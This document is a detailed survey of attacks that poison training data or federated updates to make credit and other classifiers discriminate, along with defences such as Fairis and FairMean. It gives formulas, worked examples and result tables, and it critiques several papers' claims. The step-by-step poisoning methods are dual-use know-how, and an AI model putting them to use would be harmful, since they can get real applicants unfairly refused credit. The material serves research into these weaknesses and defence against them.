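When Ezzeldin and colleagues spread the Adult data very unevenly over the parties, FairFed combined with local corrections for bias cut the equal opportunity difference from 0.174 to 0.017, while accuracy fell from 83.5 to 83.0 percent. On census data split by US state, the difference fell only from 0.062 to 0.050. All the parties in these tests were honest, but each party calculates its own scores and weights, so a dishonest one could falsify them.

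### Poisoning the updates

A dishonest party in federated learning can still falsify its records. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who swap the protected attribute throughout their own data, so that women's records count as men's and men's as women's, and then train as usual. A dishonest party can also leave its records alone and tamper with the model update directly. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that this attack is stronger because the update need not match anything that ordinary training on any data would produce.

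The crudest way to use this freedom is to outweigh everybody else. Rance and Svoboda (2023), in *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning*, work out the update an attacker has to send. With ten parties of equal size, if the attacker wants the average to be m and expects each honest party to send u, it should send

v = 10m − 9u

Suppose nine honest parties each send an update that raises one of the model's weights by 0.1, and the attacker wants the average of all ten updates to lower it by 0.1. The attacker has to send −1.9, because (−1.9 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = −0.1. That is 19 times the size of an honest update, so a server that limits the size of updates would weaken the attack.

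Rance and Svoboda tried the method on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. In each test, one party out of 3, 10 or 30 was malicious. With ten parties, the model was 92 percent accurate on the two classes the attacker favored and less than 1 percent accurate on the other eight. Overall accuracy fell from 91 to 19 percent. Nobody would deploy a model this inaccurate, so the experiment shows how much one party can control an unprotected average, but not that the party could discriminate unnoticed.

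### Hiding the bias where the model has room

Meerza and Liu (2024), in *EAB-FL*, designed an attack that does more to stay hidden. The malicious party leaves its records as they are and prepares its update in three stages:

1. It trains the model normally, which produces the update an honest party would have sent.
2. It estimates how each of its records from the advantaged group affects the model's accuracy on the targeted group, and selects those that do the most harm to it.
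3. It finds the parts of the network that contribute least to predictions for the advantaged group, and trains mainly those parts on the selected records.

The last stage minimizes

loss on the selected records + γ × Σ (relevance × change²) + ρ × distance from the honest update

Relevance is a score for how much a part of the network contributes to its predictions. The γ term penalizes changes to the important parts, which preserves accuracy for the advantaged group. The ρ term keeps the whole update close to the honest one, which leaves little for the server's outlier checks to detect.

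The main tests used Adult and two collections of face photographs. The results below are for Adult, where the groups were white and non-white people and each participating party had a 20 percent chance of being malicious.

| Averaging rule | Attack | Equal opportunity difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | None | 0.25 | 83% |
| FedAvg | Poisoned records | 0.27 | 79% |
| FedAvg | EAB-FL | 0.41 | 80% |
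| FairFed | None | 0.18 | 80% |
| FairFed | Poisoned records | 0.23 | 75% |
| FairFed | EAB-FL | 0.29 | 78% |

The poisoned records come from an attack by Solans and colleagues, which Meerza and Liu adapted so that each malicious party ran it on its own data. The adapted attack widened the gap much less than Meerza and Liu's own attack did, and it reduced accuracy more. Meerza and Liu suggest that the honest parties' updates outweighed its effect. Their own attack targets the shared model again in every round, so it can make up for whatever the honest parties undid in the previous round.

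A server can try to filter out suspicious updates. One filter, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbors. In tests on one of the face datasets, Krum sometimes rejected the malicious update, but the equal opportunity difference still ended above 0.3 in most cases, compared with 0.23 without an attack. Two other filters, which look for dissimilar updates, failed to detect the malicious update.

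In one part of their paper, Meerza and Liu report the difference of 0.41 on that dataset with 10 percent of participants malicious, and in another part with 30 percent, so it's unclear how many attackers the result requires. To show that the effect lasts after the attackers leave, they made every participant in one round malicious, which is far more than a single dishonest bank could arrange. They mention loan decisions as a motive but did not test the attack on lending data.

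### Rewarding the gap directly

Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, use a simpler method and did test it on lending data. Ordinary training minimizes the model's loss. Their malicious party instead minimizes

loss − λ × gap between groups

The minus sign means that a wider gap lowers the total, so training pushes the model to predict well and discriminate as much as possible. The gap is usually the difference between two groups' approval rates, called the statistical parity difference. Because approval decisions jump from no to yes, this gap has no useful gradient, so the attacker estimates one by nudging the weights slightly in both directions and measuring how the gap changes.

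The experiments had ten parties, one or two of them malicious, and the results are averages over ten runs. The table gives the statistical parity difference on the UCI Credit Card dataset. Median and trimmed mean combine the parties' values for each model weight while ignoring extreme ones. In FairTrade, each party limits the statistical parity difference during its own training, while the system searches for a good balance between fairness and accuracy.

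| Rule | No attack | One malicious party | Two malicious parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.108 | 0.129 | 0.201 |
| Krum | 0.023 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| Median | 0.091 | 0.125 | 0.160 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.110 | 0.128 | 0.185 |
| FairFed | 0.106 | 0.125 | 0.213 |
| FairTrade | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

One malicious lender in ten widened the gap under FedAvg modestly, by about two percentage points, and two widened it by nine. FairFed didn't protect the model, probably because all the parties held similar customers, which left the rule little information to use. Krum and FairTrade had the smallest gaps, although two attackers undid most of FairTrade's advantage.

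The attack did not reduce accuracy under FedAvg, so a lender watching accuracy would not have noticed it. But accuracy was only 59 to 69 percent across all the rules, below the 78 percent that a model would reach by predicting that every customer repays.

Kasyap and colleagues say that the attack increased bias by up to 90 percent. That figure comes from a different dataset, on which the gap under FairTrade rose from 0.001 to 0.010. They divided the increase of 0.009 by the gap after the attack. The usual method is to divide by the original gap, which gives 900 percent, but the approval rates still ended up one percentage point apart. Their method also understates other increases, such as the rise from 0.108 to 0.201 in the table, which is 86 percent by the usual method and 46 percent by theirs.

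The attack was much stronger when the parties had data on different kinds of people, as lenders in different regions would. On Adult, two malicious parties in this setting raised the gap under FedAvg from 0.314 to 0.986, so the model gave the good outcome to nearly everybody in one group and nearly nobody in the other. Accuracy also fell from 72 to 50 percent, which would reveal the attack.

Kasyap and colleagues ran EAB-FL on Adult with one malicious party in ten and similar data for each party. Under FedAvg, the statistical parity difference was 0.371 with or without EAB-FL, but rose to 0.443 with their own attack. Meerza and Liu had tested EAB-FL with about twice that share of attackers. Together, the results suggest that a single dishonest lender could have trouble making EAB-FL work in a group of ten.

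### Fairis: less influence for biased parties

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, designed an averaging rule, released in August 2026, to contain attacks of this kind. Each party reports its equal opportunity difference Fₖ, measured on its own data, and the server gives it the weight

(η − Fₖ) / Σ (η − Fⱼ)

The sum runs over all parties, and η is a setting slightly above 1. The more biased a party's model is, the less influence the party gets. In the paper's example with η = 1.01, three parties have differences of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18. Subtracting these from 1.01 leaves 0.16, 0.79 and 0.83, so the most biased party gets 9 percent of the influence and the others get 44 and 47 percent. The server also shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size C. Without that limit, the attacker could make up for having little influence by sending a very large update, as in Rance and Svoboda's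 attack.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that a party loses influence whenever its own reported gap grows and the other parties' gaps stay the same, and they checked the algebra in the Lean proof assistant. A party's contribution to the change in the shared model in any round cannot exceed its weight times C. Every party also keeps some influence, which they consider important because a party with a poor fairness score may be the only one that serves a particular minority. FairFed, by contrast, can reduce such a party's weight to zero.

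The guarantee depends on the attacker telling the truth about its own bias. A bank that sends a discriminatory update also has an incentive to report a gap of zero, and Fairis would then give its update the largest possible weight. Trivedi and colleagues call this their sharpest limitation. The server would need proof that the bank had computed the gap correctly, which verifying the sender's identity would not provide. GuardFed avoids the problem by having the server measure the fairness of each update itself on a small set of clean records, but somebody has to collect trustworthy records that include the protected attribute. Fairis needs that attribute too, and many American lenders have not been allowed to ask for it.

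Fairness scores can also mislead when every lender reports them honestly. Suppose one lender has 99 creditworthy applicants from group A and one from group B, and the shared model approves them all. Another lender has one from group A and 99 from group B, and the model, which has learned to avoid that lender's neighborhood, refuses them all. Each lender's approval rate is the same for both groups, so both lenders report a difference of zero. Across the two lenders, however, the model approves 99 percent of creditworthy applicants from group A and 1 percent from group B.

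The experiments used three parties, one of them malicious, with an attack much like that of Kasyap and colleagues. On UCI Credit Card, the attacker's influence fell as the attack got stronger:

| Attack strength | Change in the accuracy of the attacker's model | Attacker's influence under Fairis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 points | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 points | 20% |
| 1 | 3.8 points | 15% |
| 2 | 11.1 points | 5% |

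Trivedi and colleagues compare these figures with equal weights of 33 percent per party. By that standard, Fairis cut the attacker's influence by 41 percent at a strength of 0.5, where the attack barely affected accuracy and would be very hard to notice. They chose equal weights because Fairis also doesn't factor in how much data a party has. But a lender would otherwise most likely use FedAvg, which weights parties by data size and would have given the attacker only 21 percent because it held fewer records than average. Fairis gave the attacker more influence than FedAvg would have at the lowest strength and about the same at 0.5. A variant of Fairis that also takes data size into account gave the attacker under 1 percent at the highest strength.

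Fairis failed on the Adult dataset. At the three lower strengths, it gave the attacker slightly more than an equal share because the honest parties' models were more biased than the attacker's. The formula penalizes a party only for being worse than the group average, so it offers no protection when the whole group is already unfair.

Reducing the attacker's influence also does not guarantee better treatment for borrowers. At the highest attack strength on UCI Credit Card, the honest parties' average equal opportunity difference was 0.41 under Fairis and 0.49 under FedAvg, but the two methods were nearly equal on German Credit (0.39 and 0.38) and Adult (0.51 and 0.52). These are averages of only three runs. In a ten-party test on UCI Credit Card with no attacker, Fairis did somewhat worse than FedAvg, though the results varied too much to be sure. Trivedi and colleagues did not test FairTrade,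 and say that this is the most important experiment missing from their work.

The researchers also looked for a way to cheat FairFed without lying. FairFed gives more weight to parties whose score is close to the overall score, so an attacker can aim for exactly that score and gain weight while staying biased. In a small simulation with two honest parties, the attacker had all the influence after four rounds. The trick worked much less well with real training. On German Credit, the attacker's weight rose only from 34.2 to 34.9 percent, and it had to give up most of its bias to get there, because the honest parties were almost perfectly fair on their own data. On the other two datasets, it never matched the overall score.

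### Fairness between lenders

Research on federated learning often uses "fairness" in a different sense. *FairMean* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, September 2026) defines it as the shared model being about equally accurate for every party. In lending, that would protect a small rural bank from getting a model that only works for big-city customers. It would not protect single men, because a model that refuses them at every bank could still be equally accurate at all the banks, and so perfectly fair by this definition.

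FairMean gives more weight to parties on whose data the model does badly. The difficulty is that false labels also make a model do badly, so the rule could end up favoring an attacker. Zheng and colleagues therefore cap the extra weight. Each party multiplies its own update by a factor that depends on its loss z, and the server then takes a plain average of the results. The factor is

1 + κ × z / (z + τ)

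This cannot exceed 1 + κ. In a test on photographs with ten parties, two of which had random false labels, accuracy for the worst-off honest party was 38 percent under FedAvg and 52 percent under FairMean.

A lender that marked its single men as defaulters would probably benefit from the same rule. Its labels would contradict those of the other nine lenders, so the shared model would do badly on that lender's records, and FairMean would give those records more weight, up to the cap.

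## How are poisoned records chosen to widen the gap between groups?

The dishonest bank in Hayes and Ohrimenko's experiments overwrites records by a fixed rule, without checking how this will affect the model. An attacker with a model to practise on can estimate how much a false record would widen the gap between two groups, then adjust the record to widen it further.

### Two problems, one inside the other

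The attacker cannot set the model's weights, only choose records, which the lender then trains on in the usual way. Papers on these attacks therefore write the attacker's task as one optimization problem with another inside it:

choose poisoned records P to maximize G(θ*), where θ* is the set of weights that minimizes the training loss on the clean records plus P

The inner problem is ordinary training. In the outer problem, the attacker uses some measure G to score how unequally the trained model treats the groups in a separate set of clean records, and then revises the poisoned records P.

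A very simple lender makes this easier to follow. Suppose it looks only at income and sets its cut-off halfway between the average income of past repayers and that of past defaulters. It has nine repayers, who earn $60,000 on average, and nine defaulters, who earn $40,000, so the cut-off is $50,000. The attacker adds one false defaulter with an income of x thousand dollars, and the new cut-off, also in thousands, is

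½ × (60 + (360 + x) / 10) = 48 + x / 20

The attacker scores the result on five applicants from each group. Those in group A earn $45,000, $55,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000. Those in group B earn $40,000, $46,000, $51,500, $52,500 and $65,000.

| False defaulter's income | Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false record | $50,000 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.20 |
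| $60,000 | $51,000 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.20 |
| $80,000 | $52,000 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| $100,000 | $53,000 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.60 |
| $160,000 | $56,000 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.40 |

The attacker's best choice is a false defaulter with an income of around $100,000, because a higher income would also lead the lender to reject an applicant from group A. The lender never learns who belongs to which group. The attack works because several people in group B earn just over the original cut-off.

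With one feature and one false record, the attacker can try every value. But a real model has dozens of features, and retraining it for every possible record would take too long. The gap also changes in jumps. Any income between $90,000 and $140,000 gives the same gap of 0.60, so the attacker usually can't learn from a small change to the false record which direction to adjust it.

### A smooth substitute for the disparate impact ratio

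Solans and colleagues wanted to lower the disparate impact ratio, which moves in jumps too. They replaced it with a loss that changes smoothly. For scoring purposes, the attacker pretends that the right answer is approval for everybody in the disadvantaged group and refusal for everybody in the advantaged group, and measures how wrong the model is by that standard:

G = Σ ℓ(xₖ, approve) over the disadvantaged group + (p / m) × Σ ℓ(xⱼ, refuse) over the advantaged group

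Here ℓ is an ordinary loss for one person, and p and m are the numbers of people in the disadvantaged and advantaged groups. The factor p / m gives the two groups equal weight.

Suppose the model puts the chance of repayment at 70 percent for a typical disadvantaged applicant and 80 percent for a typical advantaged one. With the logarithmic loss used in logistic regression, they contribute −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and −ln 0.2 = 1.61, for a total of 1.97. If a false record moves the estimates to 60 and 85 percent, the total rises to 2.41. With a cut-off at 50 percent, no decisions change, so the disparate impact ratio stays the same, but the attacker can tell from the higher loss that the record pushes the model in the intended direction. When Solans and colleagues plotted both quantities for an example with two features, the loss looked like a smoothed version of the ratio turned upside down, since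 the attacker wants a high loss and a low ratio.

The attack's stated goal is to harm fairness without much harm to accuracy. However, its loss does not reward accuracy, because it does not depend on whether anyone repaid. Any accuracy the model keeps comes from the clean records left in the training set.

### Following the gradient through training

A smooth score has a gradient, but the poisoned record affects the score only by way of training. In the income example, raising the false defaulter's income by $1,000 raises the cut-off by $50, and the higher cut-off then changes the approval rates. The attacker multiplies the two effects. For a linear model with many weights, Solans and colleagues give the product as

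∇ₓG = −(∇ₓ∇_θ T) (∇²_θ T)⁻¹ ∇_θ G

T is the lender's training loss. The first factor describes how the poisoned record's pull on the weights changes as its features change. The middle factor accounts for how sharply the loss over all the training data rises as the weights change. The last factor, ∇_θ G, is the direction in which changing the weights would widen the gap. After training the model once, the attacker can use this formula to estimate the effect of every possible small adjustment, then make the best one, retrain and repeat. The method keeps each feature within the range found in real records.

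The search can stall at its starting point if the model already classifies the false record correctly, because moving the record slightly then has almost no effect on the weights and the gradient is close to zero. Solans and colleagues therefore start from real records with reversed labels.

### Results on synthetic data and COMPAS

Solans and colleagues first tested the attack on 2,000 invented people with two ordinary features and a group label. They varied how far apart the groups were and trained both logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which separates the two outcomes with a straight boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest records. The attack widened the gap in every setting, especially when the groups were far apart, and moderately reduced accuracy.

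On the synthetic data, the poisoned models wrongly gave the good outcome to more people in the privileged group. Surprisingly, they also wrongly refused slightly fewer people in the unprivileged group. The gap therefore widened because the models favored the privileged group, not because they turned away more qualified people in the other. Solans and colleagues attribute this to the attack's goal of preserving accuracy, although their loss function does not include that goal.

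The results on COMPAS, with records of 6,167 defendants, fit the usual idea of discrimination better. The attack generally increased wrongful bad outcomes for the unprivileged group and undeserved good ones for the privileged group, and both effects grew with the amount of poison. A standard poisoning attack designed only to cause errors affected fairness far less. The attacker with full knowledge got steady results, but the weaker attacker, who designed the records against a surrogate model, got erratic ones once the poison passed about 20 percent and sometimes lowered accuracy so much that the victim would easily have noticed.

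In one study, poisoned records designed against logistic regression also worked well against naive Bayes and support vector machines. They had more limited effects on decision trees, which sort people with a series of yes-or-no questions, and on random forests, which combine many trees. This is probably because the attack slightly tilts a model's decision boundary, whereas a tree keeps the same questions until the data changes enough to make a different one better. The difference matters for lending, where models built from many trees are common.

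In a 2025–26 master's thesis, *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ruiz Guinazu reran the attack on five datasets, including German Credit and COMPAS. With budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.15, the attack had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy or approval gap of ordinary logistic regression, but it did affect models trained with fairness constraints. Ruiz Guinazu concludes that the vulnerability comes from the constraints and not from logistic regression itself. That seems too strong, because each run optimized only one poisoned point, while the original method can optimize many in turn. Still, the result suggests that the attack needs either careful tuning or a large budget to work on an ordinary model.

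### Raising the covariance between group and decision

Mehrabi and colleagues designed two attacks. Their influence attack uses the same two-level scheme with a different score:

G = classification loss + λ × (1 / N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the advantaged group and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the average of z, and d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the model's decision boundary, positive on the approval side and negative on the refusal side. The sum, divided by N, is the covariance between group membership and this distance. When the groups are equally large, it equals a quarter of the advantaged group's average distance minus the disadvantaged group's. For example, if the averages are 1.5 for advantaged applicants and 0.5 for disadvantaged ones, the covariance is 0.25. Moving the averages to 2.5 and −1.5 raises it to 1.

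Earlier work on fair classification limited this covariance to make models fairer, whereas the attack maximizes it. The covariance is a rough measure of discrimination, because moving already approved people further from the boundary raises it without changing anyone's decision.

The score includes the classification loss, so the influence attack also tries to make the model less accurate. It therefore suits the attacker who wants to discredit an agency's model better than the bank that wants to stay hidden. When the setting λ is low, the method acts much like an ordinary attack on accuracy, and raising λ does more damage to fairness. To simplify the search, the attack adjusts only two records, one from each group, and fills the rest of the budget with copies of them.

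### Placing false records next to real people

The anchoring attack is much faster because it needs no gradients. The attacker picks a real person from the disadvantaged group with a good label and adds similar false records from the same group with bad labels. The attacker does the reverse for a real person from the advantaged group with a bad label. In lending, if women were the disadvantaged group, the attacker would surround a woman who repaid with similar women who supposedly defaulted, and a man who defaulted with similar men who supposedly repaid. The model shifts its decision boundary to fit the false records and misclassifies real people nearby.

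The random version of the attack picks its two targets by chance. The non-random version picks people who have many neighbors with the same group and label, so that the shifted boundary affects more of those neighbors. This can backfire, because it takes more poisoned records to outweigh a dense cluster of correctly labelled people.

Mehrabi and colleagues set the permitted distance to zero, so the false records start as exact copies of the target with the label reversed. They also give more of the false records the rarer label, so that the two outcomes become equally common in the training data. Their German Credit training set has 800 people, of whom roughly 560 are good risks and 240 are bad. At ε = 1, the attack therefore adds about 560 copies of one person marked as a bad risk and 240 copies of another marked as a good one. The method adjusts its records to pass an anomaly detector,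 but a lender that looked for duplicates would probably notice so many identical records.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the influence and anchoring attacks on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset on drug use, and published the results as graphs rather than numbers. The influence attack widened the gaps most. Anchoring usually damaged fairness more than the loss proposed by Solans and colleagues. However, Mehrabi and colleagues inserted that loss into their own search procedure, so the comparison does not quite test the original attack. They recommend anchoring to attackers who want to preserve accuracy, but concede that it sometimes reduced accuracy considerably in their experiments.

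Other researchers had trouble reproducing these results. Two teams published replications in 2022 under the same title, *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and struggled even with the original code. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they found support for three of the five main claims. They also found that how well the attacks worked depended on the rule for when to stop the search. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022) confirmed most of the claims and published a list of corrections. They also reversed the sign of λ, which turned the influence attack into a way of reducing bias. A third team, Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022), titled its paper *[¬Re] Reproducibility Study of 'Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks'*,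 using the journal's mark for a failed replication. The evidence that these attacks can widen gaps is stronger than the evidence for any particular measurement of how much.

### Records whose label matches the group

Chan and Tong introduced the Proportional Fairness Attack in November 2025. It needs no gradient from the victim's model, so it can also target decision trees. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the data and looks for members of the advantaged group to whom it gives the bad outcome, or members of the disadvantaged group to whom it gives the good one. The attacker copies some of these records, gives the copies the opposite label, retrains the surrogate and repeats the process. In each round, the attacker uses a formula to estimate which group's records would increase the disparity more.

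All the false records follow the same pattern, in which the label depends only on the group. Naive Bayes shows why this works. Adding a record raises the classifier's score for that record's label, for people with the same features, and lowers the score for the other label. Suppose a lender has 1,000 clean records, half from each group. In group A, 300 people repaid and 200 defaulted, and in group B it was the other way round. If the attacker adds k false repayers from A and k false defaulters from B, the evidence that naive Bayes draws from membership of group A is

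P(A | repaid) / P(A | defaulted) = (300 + k) / 200

| Budget ε | False records | Ratio for group A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 26.5 |

At a ratio of 4, the classifier predicts repayment for anyone in group A unless the other features together favor default by more than four to one. This ratio grows without limit in Chan and Tong's proof, but it has hardly changed at a budget of 0.1.

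The practical attack should work faster than the table suggests, because it also weakens the other features. If the surrogate rejects group A applicants with large debts, the attacker adds records of such applicants labeled as having repaid, which makes debt a weaker predictor of default.

### How much accuracy the attack costs

Chan and Tong describe the attack as adding a "small fraction" of records with little effect on accuracy, but their main table uses ε = 1. That table also includes anchoring attacks they ran on the same data, which supply the German Credit figures missing from Mehrabi and colleagues' paper. The table below shows changes relative to a model trained on clean data. The gap is the statistical parity difference. The anchoring results are for the random version, using the most unfair of 100 candidate datasets.

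| Model, German Credit | Anchoring: gap | Anchoring: accuracy | Proportional attack: gap | Proportional attack: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.372 | −6.5 points | +0.782 | −23.5 points |
| Naive Bayes | +0.046 | −6.5 points | +0.273 | −41.0 points |
| Decision tree | −0.041 | −10.0 points | +0.637 | −21.5 points |
| k-nearest neighbors | −0.083 | −1.5 points | +0.152 | −18.5 points |

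(The last model gives each applicant the commonest outcome among the most similar past borrowers.)

The proportional attack widened the gap far more than anchoring did, and it worked on the decision tree, where anchoring slightly narrowed the gap. But it also greatly reduced accuracy. Ruiz Guinazu's logistic regression was 76 percent accurate on clean German Credit data. If Chan and Tong's model started from a similar level, the attack left it at about 52 percent, while a lender that approved everybody in this dataset would be right 70 percent of the time.

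For logistic regression, anchoring is arguably the better attack for an attacker who wants to avoid detection. It widened the gap almost half as much as the other attack did, but reduced accuracy by little more than a quarter as much. Naive Bayes, the model that the proof covers, lost the most accuracy, and its gap widened much less than that of logistic regression.

An attack that approaches complete segregation, where the model decides by group alone, must lose some accuracy because group membership only partly predicts the outcome. Calculations from Chan and Tong's statistics for their training data show that a model that used only sex, giving each sex the outcome the attacker intends, would be right for 62 percent of people in German Credit, 59 percent in the drug data and 51 percent in COMPAS. An attacker who wants to preserve accuracy therefore has to accept a smaller gap.

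In those statistics, only 30 percent of the German Credit records have the label that Chan and Tong treat as the good outcome, although 70 percent of people in the dataset are good credit risks. They appear to have coded bad credit as the good outcome, which makes women the "advantaged" group. The gap is the same size under either coding, but in practice this attack would get women refused credit.

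A lender might still miss the fall in accuracy. Chan and Tong measured it on clean records, but a lender that held out part of a poisoned file for testing would have false records in its test set. At ε = 1, about half of the test records would be false. If the model matched all the false records' labels and classified 52 percent of the real people correctly, its measured accuracy would be (100 + 52) / 2 = 76 percent, the same as before the attack. A test set from a source the attacker could not reach would reveal the problem.

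Chan and Tong show results for smaller poisoning budgets only in graphs, so the figures they state don't support the claim that a few forged records could make a lender's model decide by sex. They report that their attack generally widened the gaps more than anchoring at most budgets, but that it also caused more errors on logistic regression and naive Bayes. With little poison, it made hardly any difference whether they chose records by the surrogate's predictions or by the people's real labels.

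### True labels with altered features

The attacks described so far rely on false labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, left every label unchanged and altered only the other features. They attacked fair representation learning, in which a neural network called an encoder turns each person's record into a list of numbers that should contain as little information as possible about the protected attribute. If the encoder succeeds, any model that uses the list will treat the groups alike, even if its designers did not consider fairness.

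The attacker wants the list to reveal the group. The natural measure is mutual information, which is zero when the numbers give no clue about the group, but it has no simple formula. Liu and colleagues used an older measure of how well two groups separate, Fisher's linear discriminant. For a single number it is

(mean of group A − mean of group B)² / (variance in A + variance in B)

If the means are 0.6 and 0.4 and each variance is 0.04, the score is 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5. Moving the means apart to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the score to 2 and makes it much easier to guess somebody's group from the number.

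The effect of a training record on a deep network is too hard to compute exactly, so the attack approximates it with a method called gradient matching. The attacker takes a trained encoder and works out which change in its weights would separate the groups. They then adjust the poisoned records until ordinary training on those records would push the weights in roughly the same direction. The adjustments stay within the range of real values, and a penalty keeps them small and limits them to a few features.

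The attack succeeded against four methods of fair representation learning on two standard datasets while changing as little as 5 percent of the training data. That is a far smaller share than in Chan and Tong's table, but the attacker knew everything about the victim's model. Liu and colleagues also derive a minimum share of poisoned records that the attack needs, reasoning that the clean records add noise the poison has to overcome. The minimum rises when the network trains on smaller batches, so they suggest smaller batches as a possible defence.

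### Smaller and less obvious groups

An attacker can target a narrower group than everyone of one sex or race. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks that make a model misclassify one part of the population without affecting the rest. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places these attacks between those that lower accuracy for everyone and those that target a few particular records. The attacker can define the group by its features, for example as young single men in one town, or use an algorithm to find clusters of similar people.

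As in a contamination attack, the victims are ordinary people whose records contain no trigger. Jagielski and colleagues prove that under some assumptions no defence can stop such an attack. Defence is difficult partly because a small group's records may be the only evidence of how that group behaves, so if most of them are false, there is nothing to check them against.

A fairness audit can also miss an attack on a small group. Suppose a lender has 100 women among its applicants and normally approves 60 of them. If an attack makes it reject all six women it would have approved from one district, no woman from that district is approved, but the approval rate for women overall falls only from 60 to 54 percent, which could pass for ordinary variation.

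*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested strong attacks on many subgroups of the Adult dataset and found that some were much easier to attack than others. Averaging results across groups could therefore make a model look safer than it is for the most vulnerable group.

### Comparing the budgets and the costs

The table compares the attacks by their effect on the gap between two groups. Where a paper gives no figures in its text, the table describes the result in words.

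| Attack and source | Data | Budget | What the attacker knows | Effect on the gap | Cost in accuracy | Was the model given the protected attribute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, Solans and colleagues | Synthetic | Not stated | Everything, or only similar data | Wider in every setting | Moderate | Apparently not |
| Gradient attack, Solans and colleagues | COMPAS | Varied, to beyond 20% | Everything, or only similar data | Wider with more poison | Modest, but large for the weaker attacker above about 20% | Apparently |
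| Gradient attack, Ruiz Guinazu | Five datasets, including German Credit | 0.01 to 0.15 | Similar data and the type of model | No significant change | No significant change | Listed separately from the features |
| Influence attack, Mehrabi and colleagues | German Credit, COMPAS, drug use | Up to 1 | Everything | Widest of the attacks they compared | Adjustable | Yes |
| Random anchoring, run by Chan and Tong | German Credit | 1 | The training data | +0.372 | 6.5 points | Yes |
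| Proportional attack, Chan and Tong | German Credit | 1 | The training data and a surrogate | +0.782 | 23.5 points | Yes |

The Ruiz Guinazu row and the last two rows are for ordinary logistic regression. The two large increases in the gap come from training sets in which half the records are false. The only numerical test in the table with 15 percent or fewer false records showed no reliable effect, although it used a weak version of the attack. Much of the difference between papers may come from the share of false records rather than from how clever the method is.

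### When the model sees only proxies

Chan and Tong, like Mehrabi and colleagues, gave their models the protected attribute as an input, and neither paper repeats the experiments without it. The largest published gaps therefore come from models that could use sex directly. A lender trying to obey American law would generally avoid using such a model.

If a model isn't given each applicant's group, the gap has an upper limit, however many records the attacker poisons. Suppose 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B live in a certain district, and nothing else in the lender's records differs between the groups. The most discriminatory model possible approves everybody in that district and refuses everybody else, which gives a statistical parity difference of 0.40. A model given each applicant's group could reach 1. The limit rises as the lender collects more features that differ between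 the groups, so buying detailed data on phone use or shopping may let an attacker create a larger gap.

Deleting the column that records people's group does not stop every attack, judging by the closest experiments. In Solans and colleagues' synthetic data, the group label was apparently not among the model's inputs, yet the attack still widened the gap, especially when the groups' other features were far apart. Liu and colleagues' encoder also never received the protected attribute as an input, but altering 5% of the training data made its output reveal more about people's groups. It is unknown how much deleting the column would have reduced the 0.782 in Chan and Tong's table, but some of the planted link would probably remain because the attack relabels real people's records.

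## Does a fairness constraint protect the model?

A fairness constraint is a limit, usually written δ, on the measured gap between two groups. The lender looks for the most accurate model whose gap on the training data is no larger than δ. A δ of 0.1 on true positive rates allows a gap of ten percentage points, and a δ of 0 requires exact equality. A lender might hope that this limit would block a planted bias against single men, because a model that must treat them like everybody else cannot just refuse them.

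This hope is reasonable against the crudest attack. In the earlier file of 1,000 loans, 160 of the 200 single men and 640 of the 800 other borrowers repaid. Suppose a clean model approves 90 percent of the repayers in each group and the lender requires equal true positive rates. If an attacker adds 100 fake records of single men who defaulted, the constraint still works, because it uses only records marked "repaid" and all of those are genuine. The model must still approve about 144 of the 160 single men who repaid.

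The attacker does better by adding 100 invented single men who have high incomes and repaid. The model approves all of them, so it now approves 244 of the 260 single men in the file who repaid, or 94 percent, against 90 percent for everybody else. The model can restore equality by refusing ten more of these single men, whom it would have no reason to refuse without the fairness constraint. The invented men look too creditworthy to refuse, so the ten are real people. The true positive rate for real single men falls to 84 percent, while the measured gap is zero.

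A constraint also gives each record from a small group more weight. Ordinary training counts every mistake equally, whereas a constraint compares rates between groups. One record moves the rate of a group of 100 by about a percentage point, but moves the rate of a group of 10,000 by only about a hundredth of a point. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that fairness methods can raise the influence of underrepresented groups and so make those groups easier to attack.

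### Attacking a model through its constraint

Chang and colleagues tested how much these weaknesses matter. Their attacker wants the model to make as many mistakes as possible on new people, and knows the clean data, the type of model and the fairness constraint. The attacker chooses the poisoning data from a pool of genuine records, and either keeps the original labels (adversarial sampling) or reverses some labels (adversarial labelling).

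The most effective version of the attack uses a stand-in model with no fairness constraint. For each candidate record, Chang and colleagues compute how badly the stand-in predicts it and how wide the gap between groups would be if the whole poisoning budget consisted of copies of that record. They add the record with the highest weighted sum of the two, adjust the stand-in slightly, and repeat until they have used up the budget.

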